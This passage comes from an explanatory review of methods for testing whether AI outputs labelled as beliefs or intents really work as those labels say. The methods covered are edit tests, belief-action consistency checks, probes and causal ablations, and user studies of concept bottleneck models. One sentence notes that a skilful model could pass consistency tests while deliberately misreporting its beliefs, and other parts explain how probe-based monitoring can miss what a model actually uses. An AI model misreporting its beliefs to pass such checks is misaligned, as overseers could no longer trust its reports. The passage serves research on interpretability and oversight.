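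An easier test is to shuffle the outputs of a trained system, which measures how much the system depends on them. Shuffling the beliefs barely affected BDIBottleneck's predictions in the main experiment. When Doering and colleagues trained it on more false beliefs, the effect was about six times as large, with a KL divergence of 0.012. The network therefore relied more on beliefs when they mattered more often, but the effect was still small.

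### Edit tests

Shuffling shows that an output matters, but an edit test can show whether it matters in the way its name implies. BDIBottleneck's beliefs passed this test only weakly and inconsistently.

A reviewer can make this test stricter by changing the belief in steps. As the output for a café moves from "open" to "closed", the probability that the pedestrian is going there should fall steadily. Doering and colleagues found that the response was small and sometimes noisy in their main data, but more regular when they added false beliefs.

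The test also needs a control edit of the same size that should not have that effect, such as closing a place the pedestrian never visits. Without one, a reviewer could mistake a general disturbance caused by the edit for a response to the belief. When a correct edit has the wrong effect, a later stage may be at fault, so the reviewer also has to check whether each stage performs its named operation.

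### New conditions and a second use

A mislabeled output often does no harm until conditions change, as with the car that treated pedestrians as red lights. The most useful new conditions to test are those in which the intended meaning and a likely shortcut would produce different outputs.

Doering and colleagues held out two belief patterns from training. In one of them, the pedestrian believes two places are closed that no pedestrian in the training data believed were closed, so nothing in training pushed the network to report those places as closed. BDIBottleneck predicted destinations well under the held-out patterns, but its destination predictions barely depend on its beliefs, so this is weak evidence that the beliefs were correct. A reviewer should score the belief output itself on those two places.

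They also tested moments when a pedestrian passes within 50 metres of a place she rarely visits on the way to one she likes. A network that picks the nearest place would fail here. Overall, BDIBottleneck ranked the true destination above the nearby place more often than the networks without belief and desire labels did. However, results varied between belief patterns, and each pattern had few such cases.

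A belief should also be useful for more than one decision. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tests this with 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a language model answered 16 prompts asking for probabilities, bets and other decisions. The researchers inferred the model's degree of belief, a single number, from some answers and used it to predict the others.

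For the most capable models, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. They stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the method on two areas and tested it on the third. Weaker models were less consistent. For example, they often acted only at a higher probability if the prompt described the decision as a bet.

Even a consistent belief may not last beyond one conversation. In two models examined more closely, about half of the variation in the probabilities a model stated for the same case depended on the reasoning it had just written. Consistency also doesn't show that an output means what its label says, since a network could mistake every pedestrian for a red light in every task.

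### Whether actions fit the stated belief

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) describes two tests that need no access to a model's internals and no assumption about its goals.

The first is sufficiency, which means that once we know the stated belief, knowing the action should not help us predict the truth any better. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. In a separate conversation, the model diagnoses the disease in 40 of these patients. Of those 40, 18 (45%) are ill, compared with 12 (20%) of the other 60, so the model's decisions contain information that its stated belief left out.

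The other test is monotonicity. As the stated probability of disease rises, the model should shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill.

Yamin and colleagues tested four model settings on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations failed the sufficiency test, though often by a small margin. Adding the action to the stated belief reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, the smallest model, and by 5 to 6% for the others. Monotonicity held clearly in nine combinations and failed clearly in one.

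Passing both tests shows only that the model behaves like some agent that holds the stated belief. A skilful enough model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

### Measuring the belief-action gap

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* also estimates what the agent wants, to calculate how much the agent loses by acting against its belief. The agent is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. In a 9 × 9 grid world, it has to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step it sees the whole grid and whether it has the key, writes out its reasoning, and chooses one of four directions. The data cover 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

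The researchers decoded the model's beliefs with probes, small classifiers trained to read a fact from the model's activations, the numbers inside its network. Separate probes read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers combined the probes' outputs into a probability for each of the 142 possible states. They did this at the end of the prompt and again at the end of the reasoning. For the first reading, they also made the model choose an action without reasoning.

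They then inferred a value for each state from the model's choices, assuming that it tends to move towards states it values more. If Q(s, a) is the value of the state that action a leads to from state s, the regret of an action is the difference between its value and that of the best action. Averaged over the decoded belief, regret splits into two parts:

R = max over a′ of E[Q(s, a′)] − E[Q(s, a)]

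I = E[max over a′ of Q(s, a′)] − max over a′ of E[Q(s, a′)].

R, the belief-action gap, is the loss from not choosing the best action given the belief. I, the value of knowing the state, is how much the agent could gain by learning the true state before acting.

Suppose the belief gives two states a probability of 0.5 each:

| Action | Value in state 1 | Value in state 2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
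| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An agent that knew the state would choose a in state 1 and b in state 2, and average 0.9. If the agent chooses b without knowing the state, R = 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and I = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the total regret is 0.5. Choosing a instead would reduce R to 0 but leave I at 0.4.

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| R, the belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
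| I, the value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Entropy (uncertainty) of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |
| Decoded position exactly right | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Decoded position right to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

The last two rows are for states that the probes had not seen in training, where R also fell, from 0.316 to 0.199. The researchers conclude that reasoning made the actions fit the beliefs better, even though the decoded beliefs became less precise.

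However, a less precise belief can lower R by itself. If the agent in the example were certain of state 1, choosing b would give R = 1 and I = 0. With the same action and values, a 50–50 belief gives R = 0.1. Part of the measured fall may therefore come from probes that decode the state less precisely after reasoning. The agent can see the whole grid, so the decoded uncertainty may come more from the probes than from the agent.

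The inferred values are also rough, so an action that conflicts with them may not conflict with what the agent wants. The values predicted 29.2% of the actions in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while random guessing among the four directions would be right 25% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the values are only inferred and that their measurements do not identify the cause of each failure.

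Direct questions give simpler evidence of a gap. In three cases the agent walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly said that direction was blocked. In another test, the researchers tracked which action the model favoured as it reasoned and repeatedly asked it six questions about the current state. The favoured action changed 682 times, but in only 14 of those cases did any answer change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct. These answers are also limited evidence, because a question can prompt the model to work out something it wasn't using when it chose the action.

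### Editing the text and the activations

The researchers also compared edits to the written reasoning with edits to the activations. Adding a sentence that called the model's second choice the correct move made the model switch to that move in 62.5 to 100% of cases, depending on its initial confidence. Adding a neutral sentence changed the favoured move in only 9.6% of cases.

The edits changed the activations at up to 12 tokens (pieces of text) at the end of the reasoning so far. Shifting these activations in a direction associated with another action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random shift of equal size. Replacing them all with activations from another decision produced that decision's action in 20.8% of cases.

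Editing the text therefore changed the model's actions far more than editing the activations did, but neither edit tested a belief about the grid. The added sentence told the model which move to make. The researchers chose where to edit the activations because they could decode from them how decided the model was, not where it thought the walls were. A closer test of belief would add "the cell to the left is a wall" and check whether the model stopped going left. The researchers also caution that the model may still have used the information they could decode, even though the edits failed.

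### Decodable information and used information

Information that researchers can decode may have no influence on the action. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, explains why a successful probe is only weak evidence that the model uses the property it is meant to detect. The probe may detect something that correlates with the property, later layers may ignore the property, and a flexible enough probe can fit noise. The classifiers that read the predicted type of place from concept activations in the rescue game likewise did not establish whether that information influenced the action.

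Some of these problems are easy to control for. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes control tasks that give words random labels. If a probe learns the random labels as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones may come from memorisation.

Another control is to predict the same thing from the prompt alone. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), probes predicted whether an agent was about to ask a question or act, with an AUC of about 1.0 (0.5 is chance). But for one family of models, a simple predictor that used only features of the prompt reached 0.93 to 0.99, so most of what the probes predicted for those models was already predictable from the prompt.

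To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to remove it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with a truthfulness probe in Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter language model. They split the activations into 16,384 features and ranked them in two ways, by how closely they matched the probe and by how strongly the model's "true" or "false" answer responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

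In five repeats, removing 23 features that ranked highly on both lists changed an average of 10.5% of the answers. Removing 23 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 5.9%, and removing 23 random ones changed 1.0%. The probe-only features affected the probe's reading more than the shared features did, so a reviewer who watched only the probe would have picked features that affected the answers less. Removing the shared features did not make the model more honest. In one test, it changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 the other way, regardless of the facts.

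### Whether the labels help people decide

An output can pass all these checks and still be of little use to the person reading it. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested concept bottleneck models with 12 people trained in dermatology, who diagnosed skin conditions, and 104 others, who played Blackjack. The concepts brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not significantly improve their accuracy, and people sometimes trusted the model when they shouldn't have. The groups were small, with 13 people in each Blackjack group.

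Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two larger studies with 705 people in total. People judged whether emails were fraudulent in one study and told two species of sparrow apart in the other. Each person classified ten items, and the model classified eight of them correctly.

| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
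|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and six concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, people who saw concepts did better than people with no help. But they did not do significantly better overall than people who saw only the model's answer. Anyone who always copied the model would have scored 80%. The concepts helped most clearly with emails the model got wrong. People who saw fixed concepts got 68% of these right, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

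About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Excluding them raised the group's accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone. This comparison is weaker than the others because people who chose to use the feature may already have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, since excluding the same kind of people had no effect for the emails.

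They conclude that concepts are most likely to help when people find the task hard, can easily recognise the concepts and actively engage with the model. The second condition is a problem for beliefs and intents because they aren't visible, unlike a striped chest that the model missed in a photo. A teammate can't tell by looking at a player whether she thinks the kitchen is clear.
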